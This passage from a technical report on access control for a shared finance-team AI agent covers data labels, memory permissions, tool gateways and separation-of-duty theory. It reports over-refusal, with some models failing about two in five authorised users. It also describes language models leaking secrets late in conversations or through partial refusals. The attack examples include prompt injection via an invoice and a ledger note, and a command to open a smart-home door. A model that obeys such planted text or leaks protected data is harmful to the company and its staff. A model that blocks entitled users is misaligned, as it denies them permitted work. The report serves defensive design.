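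Newer language models may do better. *CI-Work* also gives each agent only one user, so it does not show how often one user's information reaches another. *GateMem* (2026) tests this with 91 long conversations, in which an average of 13 people share an agent's memory. The agent is given each requester's identity and the access rules. In the office conversations, GPT-5.4 with the full history failed 33.9% of access tests, by revealing protected information or not refusing or redacting when it should have. A retrieval system that accounted for the access rules reduced this to 19.9%, but correct answers to legitimate questions fell from 89.6% to 76.0%. In the medical conversations, the same system did not reduce access failures, and correct answers fell from 91.4% to 37.1%.

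A partial refusal can still reveal a secret. In one test, a patient's relative asked whether a record was about dermatology or a sexually transmitted infection. One memory system marked its reply as redacted but still gave the answer.

### Labels that list the permitted readers

Ordinary code can decide who may receive an answer if every piece of data carries a label listing the people who may read it. This is a form of information-flow control, which tracks what happens to data after a program has read it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to agents in a system called FIDES. In the finance channel, the method has three steps:

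1. When a tool returns data x, the gateway attaches a label L(x), the set of people who may read the source. The ledger's label is {Alice, Bob, Dana}, payroll's is {Bob, Dana} and the server logs' is {Carol}.
2. When the agent combines x and y, the result gets the label L(x) ∩ L(y), because a reader of the result may learn something about both.
3. Before an output o leaves, the gateway works out its audience A, which is everyone who can read it. It allows the output if and only if A ⊆ L(o).

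| Output | Sources | Permitted readers | Can the agent post it in the channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary of this month's spending | Ledger | Alice, Bob, Dana | No, because Carol reads the channel |
| Money left after salaries | Ledger and payroll | Bob, Dana | No, because Alice and Carol read the channel |
| Report on server failures and late payments | Ledger and logs | Nobody | No |

This rule is severe, like the intersection rule for actions. No source in the table is open to all four people, so the agent cannot post anything from the ledger, payroll or logs in the channel. It can repeat what people have already written there, such as the roofing firm's name and the 14,000 euros in Alice's message. The head of finance could also make each payment's status readable by everyone, so that the agent can announce that a payment is waiting for approval. The agent has to send any other answers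 privately.

An output's audience includes anyone who can read it later. If Alice, Bob and Dana have a separate channel and Carol joins it next month, she may be able to scroll back to an old ledger summary. The company can hide earlier messages from new members or check the labels of old posts before adding anyone. A web search also has an audience, because the search company receives the query.

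FIDES needs two changes to work in a shared channel. By default it treats the user's messages as public and checks tool calls but not replies to the user, which is reasonable for an agent with one user. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes several designs of this type that assume a trusted user. In a shared channel, a private message from Bob may mention a colleague's salary, so it needs its own label. The gateway also has to check every reply as it would an outgoing email. Costa and colleagues note that a system can apply its policy to replies as well as tool calls.

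### Keeping labels through a language model

A language model provides no reliable record of which parts of its input influenced a sentence, so FIDES gives each response the combined label of everything in the model's context. This is safe, but it quickly makes a shared conversation unusable. Suppose the agent reads payroll for Bob. Everything it writes afterwards in that conversation carries the label {Bob, Dana}. If Alice then asks when the roofing invoice is due, the gateway blocks the answer, even if the date came from her own message. If the agent then reads the logs for Carol, the label becomes empty and the agent can no longer answer anyone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this "label explosion".

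Designers have several ways to slow it down:

- **Labelling smaller pieces.** A tool can label each field of its result separately. The agent program can then give the language model a payment's due date without the bank details next to it.
- **Hiding data in variables.** If a result would tighten the conversation's label, FIDES stores it and shows the language model only a name, such as payroll_1. The agent can email payroll_1 to Dana without the language model reading it, and the gateway checks the stored data's label against the recipient.
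- **Asking a separate language model.** When the agent needs to know something about the hidden data, an isolated language model can read it and return an answer in a fixed form, such as yes or no. The policy may allow an answer that short to go to more people than the data itself.
- **Regenerating the answer.** Costa and colleagues cite a method that identifies which messages influenced a response and produces it again from only those messages. The new response then needs only their labels.

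On a benchmark of attacks hidden in documents, with policies enforced, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a simpler design when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. This suggests that hiding data selectively lets an agent complete more tasks under strict rules, although the benchmark did not measure leaks between users.

Short answers can together reveal confidential information. Seventeen yes-or-no questions such as "is it more than 60,000 euros?" can identify any salary up to 131,071 euros to the nearest euro, because 2¹⁷ is 131,072. The gateway therefore has to count related questions across conversations. Zhou and Zhang describe a system called GAAP that keeps a history of disclosures across tasks. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests replacing strict labels with estimates of how much an output reveals about each source. That might suit a long market report,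 but a salary is confidential even though it contains very little information.

Labels on data also don't cover what people can infer from the agent's behaviour. If the agent postpones the roofing payment only when salaries are unusually high, Alice can learn something about salaries from the delay. FIDES does not prevent these indirect leaks, and Costa and colleagues argue that blocking them all would make agents too restricted to be useful. Zhou and Zhang report machine-checked proofs that another design, LLMbda, limits how protected data can affect visible results, though the proofs apply only to its formal description of an agent. A simple precaution is to use the same refusal whether or not the information exists, because a reply such as "I can't discuss the redundancy plan with you" reveals to Alice that there is a plan.

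### Authorised release

Sometimes a company wants to share a result more widely than its label allows. The report on server failures and late payments, for example, is useless if nobody can read it. An authorised exception to a label is called declassification, and the owners of the sources should grant it. For this report, they are the heads of finance and engineering. Bob's permission to read payroll does not by itself entitle him to publish it, and an agent working for him should not assume it does.

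The gateway can handle a release much as it handles a payment approval. It shows the owner the exact text and its audience, and stores a digest of both alongside the record of the owner's consent. The wider label then applies only to that text, and the ledger and the rest of the conversation keep their old labels.

Owners can also set standing rules, such as letting the agent post the monthly salary total. They should check for figures that reveal more together than separately. If the total rises from 212,000 to 216,000 euros in a month when one person joined and nothing else changed, everyone can work out that the newcomer earns 4,000 euros a month.

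*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) describes checking outgoing messages in code that the agent cannot influence. The code extracts the destination and content of each message and compares their labels. If it cannot determine whether the recipient may see the data, it passes the message to a release check. Unlike a filter that receives only the outgoing text, the release check also receives all the records that may have influenced the message. It can therefore compare the text with its possible sources and detect a paraphrase or a selective omission.

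*A Vision for Access Control in LLM-based Agent Systems* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes adapting the answer to the person who asks. In its example, a senior manager and a junior analyst both request a summary of a financial report. The manager gets detailed figures, while the analyst gets an overview without sensitive figures or client names. This is more helpful than a refusal, but the paper does not test it. A language model that rewrites confidential text may leave clues to the original in the new version. When possible, the agent should write Alice's version in a fresh context that contains only the ledger, so that it cannot reveal salary data.

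### Memory and changing permissions

Long-term memory needs the same protection because it brings old information into new conversations. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes MemLeak, a study that traced leaks to searches over a shared pool of users' memories. In tests with synthetic users, storing each user's memories separately, filtering searches by owner, and checking who owned the results each prevented these leaks. *AIM* (2026) applies the restriction in the search index, so a search on one user's behalf cannot return another's private memories. Ownership alone is not enough for a note that several people should share, especially if the agent wrote it from several sources.

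Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, give each user a private memory and add a shared one. Each note carries a permanent record of who contributed it, when, which agents produced it and which resources they used. When agent a works for user u at time t, it may retrieve a shared note m only if

- agents(m) ⊆ A(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ R(a, t).

A(u, t) is the set of agents that user u may use at time t, and R(a, t) is the set of resources that agent a may use at that time. The rule checks current permissions, so a user who loses access to an agent also loses access to the shared notes that agent helped to write.

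Rezazadeh and colleagues tested the system with GPT-4o. In one experiment, five users with full access asked questions about 609 news articles. When half the questions overlapped, sharing memory reduced searches of the knowledge bases by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. In another, users in four business roles had different permissions, and partial sharing still reduced searches somewhat. A third experiment granted permissions and later revoked them. Accuracy rose and fell with access, and users reached only the agents and resources they were permitted to use at the time. None of the experiments measured how often the text of a shared note revealed something it should not have.

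As it stands, the retrieval rule would not protect the finance channel. All four people may use the same agent, and that agent can reach every resource, so every shared note meets both conditions. Carol could retrieve a note based on payroll. Only the step that decides what to store could prevent this, and in the experiments that step used a language model to redact or anonymise notes. The company could give each role its own agent, or add a condition that the user may personally read every resource the note is based on.

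That condition works best if each note stores its sources instead of a fixed list of readers. The gateway can then calculate the label whenever someone asks:

- L(m, t) = the intersection of readers(r, t) over every source r of the note m.

If Dana moves to another department, she loses access to old payroll notes as soon as she loses access to payroll. If Carol becomes an approver, she gains access to those notes without anyone editing them. For this to work, a note's list of sources has to include the original records, even when the note was made from another note. Suppose the agent shortens a payroll note to "postpone the roof until next month". The shorter note's label still depends on payroll. *MAP-Graph* (2026) handles such cases by following a memory back through the records it came from.

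The gateway should treat caches the same way and recalculate an answer's label before reusing it. Zhou and Zhang point out that a cached result can outlast access to its source, and that revoking access cannot recall information someone has already received. If Dana loses access to payroll while the agent is helping her, the salary figures are still in the language model's input, so the gateway also has to check each new reply against her current permissions.

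Shared memory can cause errors even when its labels prevent leaks. If Bob tells the agent to leave out tax when it reports amounts, the agent might later do the same for Alice, who needs the full sum. *No Attacker Needed* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of problem unintentional cross-user contamination. Personal preferences therefore belong in private memory, even when they are not confidential.

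### Separate contexts, a common grant or shared labels

A company can divide the agent's working context by person, limit it to what everyone may see, or share it and label its contents.

| Design | In the finance channel | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Separate context for each person | The agent answers Bob's payroll question without adding the figures to Alice's conversation | People repeat themselves, and the agent repeats searches |
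| Common grant | The agent reads nothing from the ledger, payroll or logs | The agent can do less as more people join |
| Labelled shared context | The agent reuses a ledger summary for Alice, Bob and Dana, and withholds it from Carol | Every tool, memory and cache must preserve labels, and owners must decide on releases |

The common grant is the easiest to check and suits a team whose members have nearly the same permissions. Separate contexts are practical with current software, but they lose some of the benefit of a shared agent. The 61% saving in *Collaborative Memory* gives a rough idea of how much searching an agent may repeat when people's questions overlap. Labels could recover much of that benefit, but even one old database that returns unlabelled results leaves a gap in the labelling. The gateway should treat such results as readable by nobody until an owner classifies them.

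Even with separate contexts, the agent must check who will see a reply before posting it. If it works out an answer in Bob's private context and then posts it in the channel, Alice and Carol will see it. For the finance channel, the best arrangement is a separate context for each task, with labels on the few items that pass between contexts. The agent should reply privately by default and post only short status messages in the channel. When Bob asks whether the company can afford the roof, the agent sends him the figures in a private message, and everyone else in the channel sees only that payment 740 is waiting for approval.

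## Choosing where the rules are enforced

The company can write a rule such as "two approvers above 10,000 euros" into the language model's instructions, program it into the tool gateway, or have the operating system and network block actions that would break it. Each layer works with different information, so a rule that is easy to enforce in one may be impossible to enforce in another.

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop | How it fails |
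|---|---|---|---|
| Language model's instructions | The whole conversation, including its purpose and any documents | Bad calls and bad replies, if the language model follows the instructions | Someone persuades or confuses the language model, or it refuses people who are entitled to help |
| Tool gateway | The call and its arguments, the requester's account and roles, approvals and earlier calls | Any call that breaks a written rule | A rule is missing or wrong, a tool does more than its description suggests, or the agent has another route to the service |
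| Operating system and network | The process's identity, the file it opens and the address it contacts | Access to any file or address that is not on a list | The list is too broad, or the harmful action uses a permitted address |

Network controls can inspect more of the traffic if a trusted intermediary decrypts it, but that intermediary then acts as a second gateway. Silverlock uses the language model's instructions only to express what the company wants and leaves enforcement to the other two layers, because people can persuade a model to ignore its instructions.

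### What developers tell their language models

Companies that make language models publish documents describing whose instructions the models should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues) sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principals" to mean those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. The main principals are Anthropic, operators (businesses that build on Claude) and users.

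In the finance channel, the company is the operator and all four employees are users. The company can state in its instructions what each employee may ask for. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgement to strict rules, but they think clear rules make most sense when errors have serious consequences or individual judgement may not be reliable enough. Both conditions apply to a payment of 14,000 euros.

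OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranks OpenAI's own rules above the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions above the user's. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, which is how the roofing firm's invoice should be treated. If two messages at the same level conflict, the language model should follow the later one.

All four employees write at user level, so if Dana asks the agent to hold a payment and Carol then writes "go ahead", the agent follows Carol by default. The company can prevent this with a developer-level instruction that lists who may hold or release payments. OpenAI updated the document in August 2026, but the changes described in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) concern other subjects, such as conversations with teenagers and questions based on false premises.

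Both companies warn that their language models do not always behave as these documents intend.

### How well language models apply the rules

Yang and colleagues, who tested 26 language models on conflicting instructions, also tested how well the models guard information. Their benchmark, Muses-Bench, has 216 access-control scenarios. In each one, the model receives a restricted resource, such as a salary database, and a list of the people who may see it. Simulated users then ask for the resource over up to ten rounds of conversation. In some versions, the unauthorised users falsely claim to have permission, invent an emergency or use role-play.

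The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users who obtained nothing restricted. The utility score is the percentage of authorised users who received what they were entitled to. These are the results for five of the language models:

| Language model | Privacy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 61.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 99.9 | 60.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 98.1 | 92.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 84.1 |
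| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 77.3 | 97.5 |

GPT-5.6-Sol almost never leaked, but it failed about two in five authorised users. If it guarded the payroll file, Bob would often have to look up the figures himself. GLM-5.3 had the best balance, but it still let through about one unauthorised user in fifty.

Many of the language models became less reliable as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. In one transcript, the older Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected an unauthorised request, then revealed a secret session ID while still refusing access to the vault. A language model that passes a single test question may therefore fail later in a long conversation.

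The other people in the conversation also affected how well the models protected private information. Yang and colleagues reran the scenarios for four language models with only one person speaking. Claude Sonnet 4.5's privacy score then fell by 6.6 points over the conversation, compared with 20.2 in the group. GPT-5.2, by contrast, leaked nothing in the group but leaked in 32% of conversations when it was alone with the attacker. A company therefore cannot assume that a language model that is safe in private chats will also be safe in a shared channel, or the reverse.

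In another test, Yang and colleagues gave the highest authority to the person with the most junior title and told the language model that authority came from responsibility for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority. The other three models' accuracy barely changed. In the finance channel, a similar bias could lead an agent to give a chief executive's request more weight than the company's rules allow.

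### Clearer instructions and fewer messages

Better instructions might seem an easy remedy. Yang and colleagues gave four language models a written policy with a verified list of each user's identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. For two of the four, they also tried removing every request except those from the highest-ranked users before the language model saw them. The table shows how accurately the language models carried out the instructions before and after each change:

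| Language model | Written policy added | Lower-ranked requests removed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7% → 68.0% | not tested |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9% → 81.4% | not tested |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5% → 45.5% | 49.5% → 64.8% |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2% → 67.5% | 60.3% → 55.2% |

The written policy helped Qwen3-30B and hurt Claude Sonnet 4.5, and removing requests helped GPT-4o-mini. The other three changes were small enough to be chance. Yang and colleagues suggest that removing a request can also remove context that the model needs. A tool gateway avoids that problem because it can leave the conversation intact and check only the resulting tool calls.

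Muses-Bench also tests language models on scheduling meetings. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. The models apparently had difficulty tracking who had said what, which supports keeping records of each person outside the model.

All of these results depend on simulated users, played by a DeepSeek language model in the access-control and meeting tests. When Yang and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini instead, privacy scores changed little, but meeting success fell by 3 to 28 points. Human raters gave a sample of 60 cases an average plausibility score of 4.2 out of 5. However, real colleagues know each other's habits and can try again next week, so the scores are better for comparing language models than for predicting how often a model would leak information in an office.

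### Harness-MU: a separate conversation for each user

Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, moved the rules of Muses-Bench out of the language model and into a program around it. If Alice and Bob both ask for the payroll total, the program handles them in four steps:

1. **The Gatekeeper**, which is ordinary code, looks up what each person may see. It finds that Bob may see payroll and Alice may not.
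2. **The Mediator**, a language model, receives those decisions and plans how to respond to each person. Its instructions forbid it to grant access to anyone the Gatekeeper has excluded.
3. **The Workers** are separate language-model calls, one for each person. The Worker that answers Bob never sees Alice's messages, so she cannot slip instructions into his conversation.
4. **The ComplianceChecker**, which is also ordinary code, searches each reply for restricted text. If Alice's reply contains any, it substitutes a fixed refusal.

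Fan and colleagues compared this design with the ordinary Muses-Bench setup, in which one language model handles everyone:

| Language model | Privacy, ordinary setup | Privacy, Harness-MU | Utility, ordinary setup | Utility, Harness-MU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.6 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 100 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

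The perfect privacy scores are less impressive than they look because the ComplianceChecker searches for the same secret strings as the privacy test, so a reply that would fail the test is unlikely to get past it. If the secret is "212,000 euros", the check would miss "a little over two hundred thousand". Fan and colleagues acknowledge that disguised secrets could evade it.

The utility scores are stronger evidence, because the ComplianceChecker cannot make a language model more helpful. The language models served authorised users much more often when the permission decision was already made and they had only one person to answer. However, the size of the gain depends partly on the setup. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 78.2 for utility in Yang and colleagues' own test but 59.7 in the ordinary setup here.

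The design also helped when users gave conflicting instructions, raising GPT-4.1 nano's accuracy from 30.9% to 78.1%. Part of this gain came from the ComplianceChecker, which runs the benchmark's own scoring checks on each reply and requests corrections, but those corrections added only about two to eight points across the four language models. Like the benchmark, Harness-MU gives priority to the highest-ranked user, so using it in the finance channel would require replacing that ranking with areas of authority.

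With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using separate conversations raised the number of language-model calls per scenario from about 6 to 51 and the amount of text processed fivefold. The total time fell from 148 to 131 seconds because the Workers run in parallel. Fan and colleagues did not test tools that change anything, so their results support the design for answering questions but not yet for releasing payments.

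### Progent and SEAgent: rules for tool calls

*Progent* (2025) describes a system that checks tool calls instead of replies. A developer can wrap the agent's tools in Progent's checks or place a proxy between the agent and the language model. Each rule allows or forbids a tool when its arguments meet certain conditions, and can specify what happens after a refusal. For example, a rule could allow draft_payment only if the account number matches the supplier register.

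Progent can set different rules for each request and revise them as the agent works. A language model can write both the initial rules and the revisions. In a shared channel, the gateway should choose the initial rules based on the requester's verified role.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out several limits of Progent. Progent does not check the agent's text replies, so it would not stop the agent from telling Alice the payroll total. Its protection depends on correct rules, and people make mistakes when they write them. Malicious text in a tool's result could also cause an automatic revision to loosen the rules. Zhou and Zhang report that Progent requires approval before it expands a policy, which reduces that risk if the approver understands what the change would allow.

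Some sequences of calls are harmful even though each call looks harmless. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) address this with SEAgent in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. SEAgent uses mandatory access control, in which an administrator sets rules that users and agents cannot change. The administrator labels each agent, tool and database with security attributes. SEAgent records their interactions as a graph, and its rules specify which paths through the graph to allow, block or refer to the user. In the finance channel, a rule could block any path from a supplier's email to a change in the supplier register, even if the text passes through a sub-agent.

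To show why such a system is needed, Ji and colleagues attacked a smart-home agent that serves an owner and guests. They combined the owner's request to read messages from guests with an attacker's instruction to open the front door. The attack often worked, even though the language model had been trained to resist such instructions. The finance channel has the same weakness if one conversation mixes Alice's requests with Bob's authority.

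In tests on two collections of attacks, SEAgent reduced the attacks' success rate to 0%. The attacks included instructions hidden in tool results, poisoned databases, untrusted agents and confused deputies. SEAgent completed as many tasks as an unprotected agent, whereas IsolateGPT, a system that isolates each tool, completed up to 34% fewer. However, Ji and colleagues assume that tools are trustworthy and that an agent exceeds its permissions only when someone attacks it, so their results do not show how well SEAgent handles mistakes that no attacker caused, such as an agent treating Bob's "it should go out today" as an approval.

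### The Agent Access Model: fewer permissions after sensitive reads

The Agent Access Model, whose task templates the finance channel already uses, combines a gateway with network controls. Silverlock explains it with an agent that reconciles a company's accounts every night:

1. When the task starts, the system allows the agent ten minutes to fetch a report from a payment processor, read two ledgers, contact the processor's support desk and post a summary for the finance team.
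2. The agent requests the report, which the company's policy marks as protected. The gateway holds the report back while the system removes access to the processor and its support desk. It releases the report only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change.
3. A note in one ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support case. If the agent tries, the gateway refuses the call. If it tries to connect to the support desk directly, the network refuses the connection.
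4. Trusted code stores the summary in a fixed format that has room for a status and totals but no free text. The agent can post only that stored summary, and only to the finance team's channel.

Silverlock calls the second step the Trust Ratchet, because a task can lose permissions but never regain them. In the finance channel, an agent that reads payroll for Bob could lose permission to post in the shared channel or search the web until that task ends. This is cruder than labelling each piece of data, since it also blocks harmless posts, but it does not require tracking which sentences came from payroll.

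The gateway and the network should run on separate software where possible, so that one bug does not disable both. They still share a policy and a record of what the task has lost. An error there could defeat both, so Silverlock requires them to refuse access if that shared system stops working.

A refusal log can help the company improve its task templates. If the agent often fails because it lacks a permission, the resource owner can consider adding that permission for future tasks. But refusals alone are poor evidence that the task needs the permission, because an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine. Silverlock reports no measurements of the design. The design also still needs separate tasks for Alice and Bob.

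### One payment through all three layers

Suppose Alice's draft of payment 740, for 14,000 euros, is complete. The agent now asks for its release:

1. The language model reads the conversation and produces a release_payment call for payment 740. Its instructions describe the two-approver rule, so it tells Alice that the payment needs approval instead of promising that the money is on its way.
2. The agent program attaches Alice's message number, M-482, and passes the call to the gateway. The gateway looks up her account and finds that a clerk may request a release but not approve one.
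3. The gateway reads the payment's record. It finds that Alice drafted the payment and nobody has approved it, so it marks the payment as waiting and asks Bob and Dana.
4. Bob and Dana approve the same digest. The gateway checks their current roles, confirms that neither of them drafted or edited the payment, and looks for holds and withdrawals. It marks their approvals as used and starts to send the payment.
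5. The gateway's process opens the bank key. The kernel allows this because the gateway's account is on the key's access list. The agent's account is not.
6. The gateway connects to the bank. The network allows the connection because the bank's address is on the gateway's list, but cannot see the amount inside the encrypted message.

Three things that could go wrong show why the company needs every layer:

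| Problem | Language model | Gateway | Operating system and network |
|---|---|---|---|
| A supplier's email claims that Dana has approved | May believe it | **Finds no approval from Dana's account and waits** | Would allow the gateway to contact the bank |
| The agent writes a program that contacts the bank directly | Wrote the program | Never receives a call | **Block the connection and access to the bank key** |
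| A registered supplier invoices for a repair that never happened | **May notice that the messages it can read mention no repair** | Finds that every field is valid | Would allow the gateway to contact the bank |

Let M be the set of actions that the language model attempts, G the set that the gateway allows, and N the set that the operating system and network allow. If every action has to pass through all three layers, the actions that can take effect are

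- M ∩ G ∩ N.

Each layer can only remove actions from the set, so a mistake in M does less damage if G and N are small. The formula fails if an action can bypass a layer.

The other layers may also fail to detect an error in the gateway. If a bug made the gateway count Bob's approval twice, neither the kernel nor the network would detect that Dana's was missing. If the company's bank offers two-person approval for large transfers, turning it on would add a check that does not depend on the company's software.

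### Would better language models make gateways unnecessary?

A company might reasonably hope that outside checks are temporary, because rules take time to write and block some legitimate work, while a sufficiently capable language model could understand the company's policy and apply it sensibly to cases nobody foresaw. GLM-5.3's scores show that a language model can be both careful and helpful.

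Progress on Muses-Bench has been uneven, though. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 5, privacy rose by 13.8 points while utility fell by 13.4. GPT-5.6-Sol, released in July 2026, scored almost the same as GPT-5.2. Models released since then may do better on both measures.

Even a very low error rate is a problem when someone can keep trying. If a language model wrongly agrees to 0.1% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is

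- 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

A gateway with a correct rule gives the same answer every time. The language model would also have to look up people's current roles in the company directory, and code that makes the same lookup can enforce the result.

The best reason to keep the gateway is that it stops an agent from releasing a large payment without the approvals the company requires. The company does not let Bob release 14,000 euros alone, even though he may be an excellent judge of invoices. An agent that could release the payment on its own judgement would remove that protection, however good its judgement was. But better language models could justify relaxing limits that exist only because agents make mistakes, such as the 500-euro limit on drafting payments for registered suppliers without a request.

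### Do gateways miss what matters?

The opposite objection is that a gateway checks an action's fields but not its meaning. It can confirm that an account number is in the register, but not that anyone repaired the roof. It can block the payroll file and still let through a payment reference that contains someone's salary. Zhou and Zhang add that a tool may start sending data to an outside service without any change to its name or arguments. The gateway would then still apply the rules set for the tool's earlier behaviour.

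Companies can reduce this problem by leaving less to interpretation. The fixed summary in Silverlock's example has no field where an agent could put account details. The payments tool could build the payment reference from the invoice number instead of accepting text from the language model. Zhou and Zhang suggest giving each tool a description of the data it reads, where it sends that data and what it changes, so the gateway can check the description against the policy. The company has to update the description whenever the tool changes, because an omission could let through something the policy forbids.

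Some questions still need judgement. Silverlock describes Google's Beyond Zero, which uses a reasoning engine to help decide whether to allow each action. Silverlock argues that Beyond Zero would work well with the Agent Access Model because strict limits leave the engine less to judge. The finance channel's automated reviewer has a similar role. It can object to a payment that meets every written rule, but it cannot approve one.

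## Checking the design before relying on it

A gateway enforces its rules even when they are wrong, so the company should look for mistakes in them before the agent handles real money. People can review single decisions by hand, and software can search for harmful sequences of decisions. The company must then test whether the running system follows the checked rules.

### Listing every decision

The four people in the finance channel can form 15 groups of requesters. With six permissions, that gives 15 × 6 = 90 decisions. The table sorts them by how many members of the group have the permission.

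| Permission | Everyone has it | Only some have it | Nobody has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| read_ledger | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| draft_payment | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| read_payroll | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| release_payment | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| read_logs | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| restart_service | 1 | 7 | 7 |
| Total | 16 | 46 | 28 |

The agent may use the permission in the 16 cases where everyone has it, subject to the usual limits and approvals, but not in the 28 where nobody does. The reviewers should spend their time on the other 46, where the union and intersection rules give different results. In each of these, the gateway should require a separate task from someone who has the permission.

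The list does not cover payment amounts. Splitting release_payment at 10,000 euros adds 15 decisions. For 20 people, the full list would have over six million entries, so a larger company would list combinations of roles instead. The finance channel's three roles form seven combinations, which give 42 decisions. With a list based on roles, rules that distinguish between individuals, such as the ban on approving one's own draft, need a separate check.

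### Correct decisions in a harmful order

Suppose the company bans anyone from being a clerk and an approver at the same time. Alice drafts a payment of 9,000 euros just before a promotion:

| Time | Action | Why the system allows it |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, 16:00 | Alice has the agent draft the payment | She is a clerk |
| Monday, 9:00 | The personnel manager removes her clerk role | The manager may remove roles |
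| Monday, 9:05 | The head of finance makes her an approver | She is no longer a clerk |
| Monday, 10:00 | Alice releases the payment | One approver is enough up to 10,000 euros |

Every decision follows the rules, and Alice never holds both roles at once, yet she has drafted and released a payment alone. Li, Tripunitara and Bizri describe the same problem in *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, using the example of an employee who orders goods, changes jobs and then authorises payment for them. They suggest clearing a person's unfinished tasks before removing a permission, or keeping a history of those tasks. Banning people from approving their own drafts, whatever the amount, would also prevent this, and would close the gap during Alice's holiday.

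### Can a right ever reach the wrong person?

Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, asked whether an algorithm could find all such problems. They started with an access matrix and a fixed set of commands that change it. Each command checks that certain rights are present, then adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys people, programs and objects. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands can put a given right into a cell that did not contain it.

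A test of whether Carol can get release_payment is useful only if it leaves out trusted people, such as the head of finance. The head of finance can make Carol an approver, so a test that includes the head of finance will always find that she can get the right. Leaving them out shows whether she could get it some other way.

Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question for every system. Their proof uses a Turing machine, a simple theoretical computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. They showed that an access matrix can imitate one:

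1. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject in the matrix, and each subject owns the next, which keeps the cells in order.
2. The symbol in a cell becomes a right that the subject has over itself. The machine's current state is another such right, held by the subject where the machine is reading.
3. Each move of the machine becomes a command that deletes the old symbol and state and enters the new ones. If the machine runs off the end of the used tape, the command creates another subject.
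4. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix if and only if the machine reaches that state.

An algorithm that always answered the safety question could therefore predict whether any Turing machine will reach its final state, which no algorithm can do. The result does not rule out proving that a particular system is safe.

Some restrictions make the question decidable. One limits each command to a single change, but that rules out even a command that creates a file and records its owner. Another bans the creation of new subjects and objects. The matrix then has a finite number of possible states, though there may be too many to search.

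Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, neither of which affects the main result. They also questioned the 1976 paper's definition of safety. If Bob loses release_payment and later gets it back, that definition counts this as a leak, even though he had the right at the start. A better question for the company is whether a specific person can get a specific right that they did not have at the start.

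The finance channel is small enough for a program to check every possible state. Four people and three roles give 12 possible memberships, or 2¹² = 4,096 role assignments. For one payment, there are 16 possible sets of people who drafted or edited it and 16 possible sets who approved it, which makes 4,096 × 16 × 16 = 1,048,576 states. Checking them all would find the case of Alice's promotion. Each additional employee multiplies the number of states by 32, so a company with ten people in the channel would need a more efficient method.

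### Does the role assignment keep duties separate?

Many practical questions are decidable but hard in the worst case. Some are NP-complete or coNP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is fast on every large example. Most computer scientists expect PSPACE-complete problems to be harder still.

Li and colleagues define a static separation-of-duty policy as a requirement that at least k people are needed to cover the n permissions for a task. A role assignment satisfies the policy if no group of k − 1 people has all n permissions between them. Their purchasing example requires at least three people to cover four steps: ordering goods, recording the invoice, checking the delivery and authorising payment. The example's role assignment fails because two employees with two roles each can cover all four steps.

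Checking a policy that requires at least k people to complete a task is coNP-complete, because a program must confirm that no smaller group has all the permissions the task needs. But the running time grows quickly only with k, which is usually small. When k = 2, the program checks whether any one person has every permission. With 1,000 employees and k = 3, it has to check 499,500 pairs, which is still easy.

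For the finance channel's smaller payments, the task needs draft_payment and release_payment, and k = 2. The original role assignment passes because nobody has both permissions, but it fails once Dana takes over the clerk's role. The rule for large payments does not fit this kind of policy. It requires three people but only two different permissions, and any approver could give either approval, so the company can check it only against the history of each payment.

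Companies often enforce separation of duty by making roles mutually exclusive. Checking that nobody holds two forbidden roles is fast, but checking that the forbidden pairs are enough to enforce separation of duty is coNP-complete. If an administrator adds draft_payment to the approver role, nobody is both clerk and approver, but Bob, an approver, can now both draft and release a payment. The company should therefore check again whenever a role's permissions change, as well as when people change roles.

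### Are there enough people to finish?

A rule can also be so strict that nobody can complete the work. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li studied whether a company can assign an eligible person to every step without breaking any rule. The problem is NP-complete even if the only rules are that certain steps need different people. It resembles colouring a map so that neighbouring countries have different colours, with steps as countries and people as colours.

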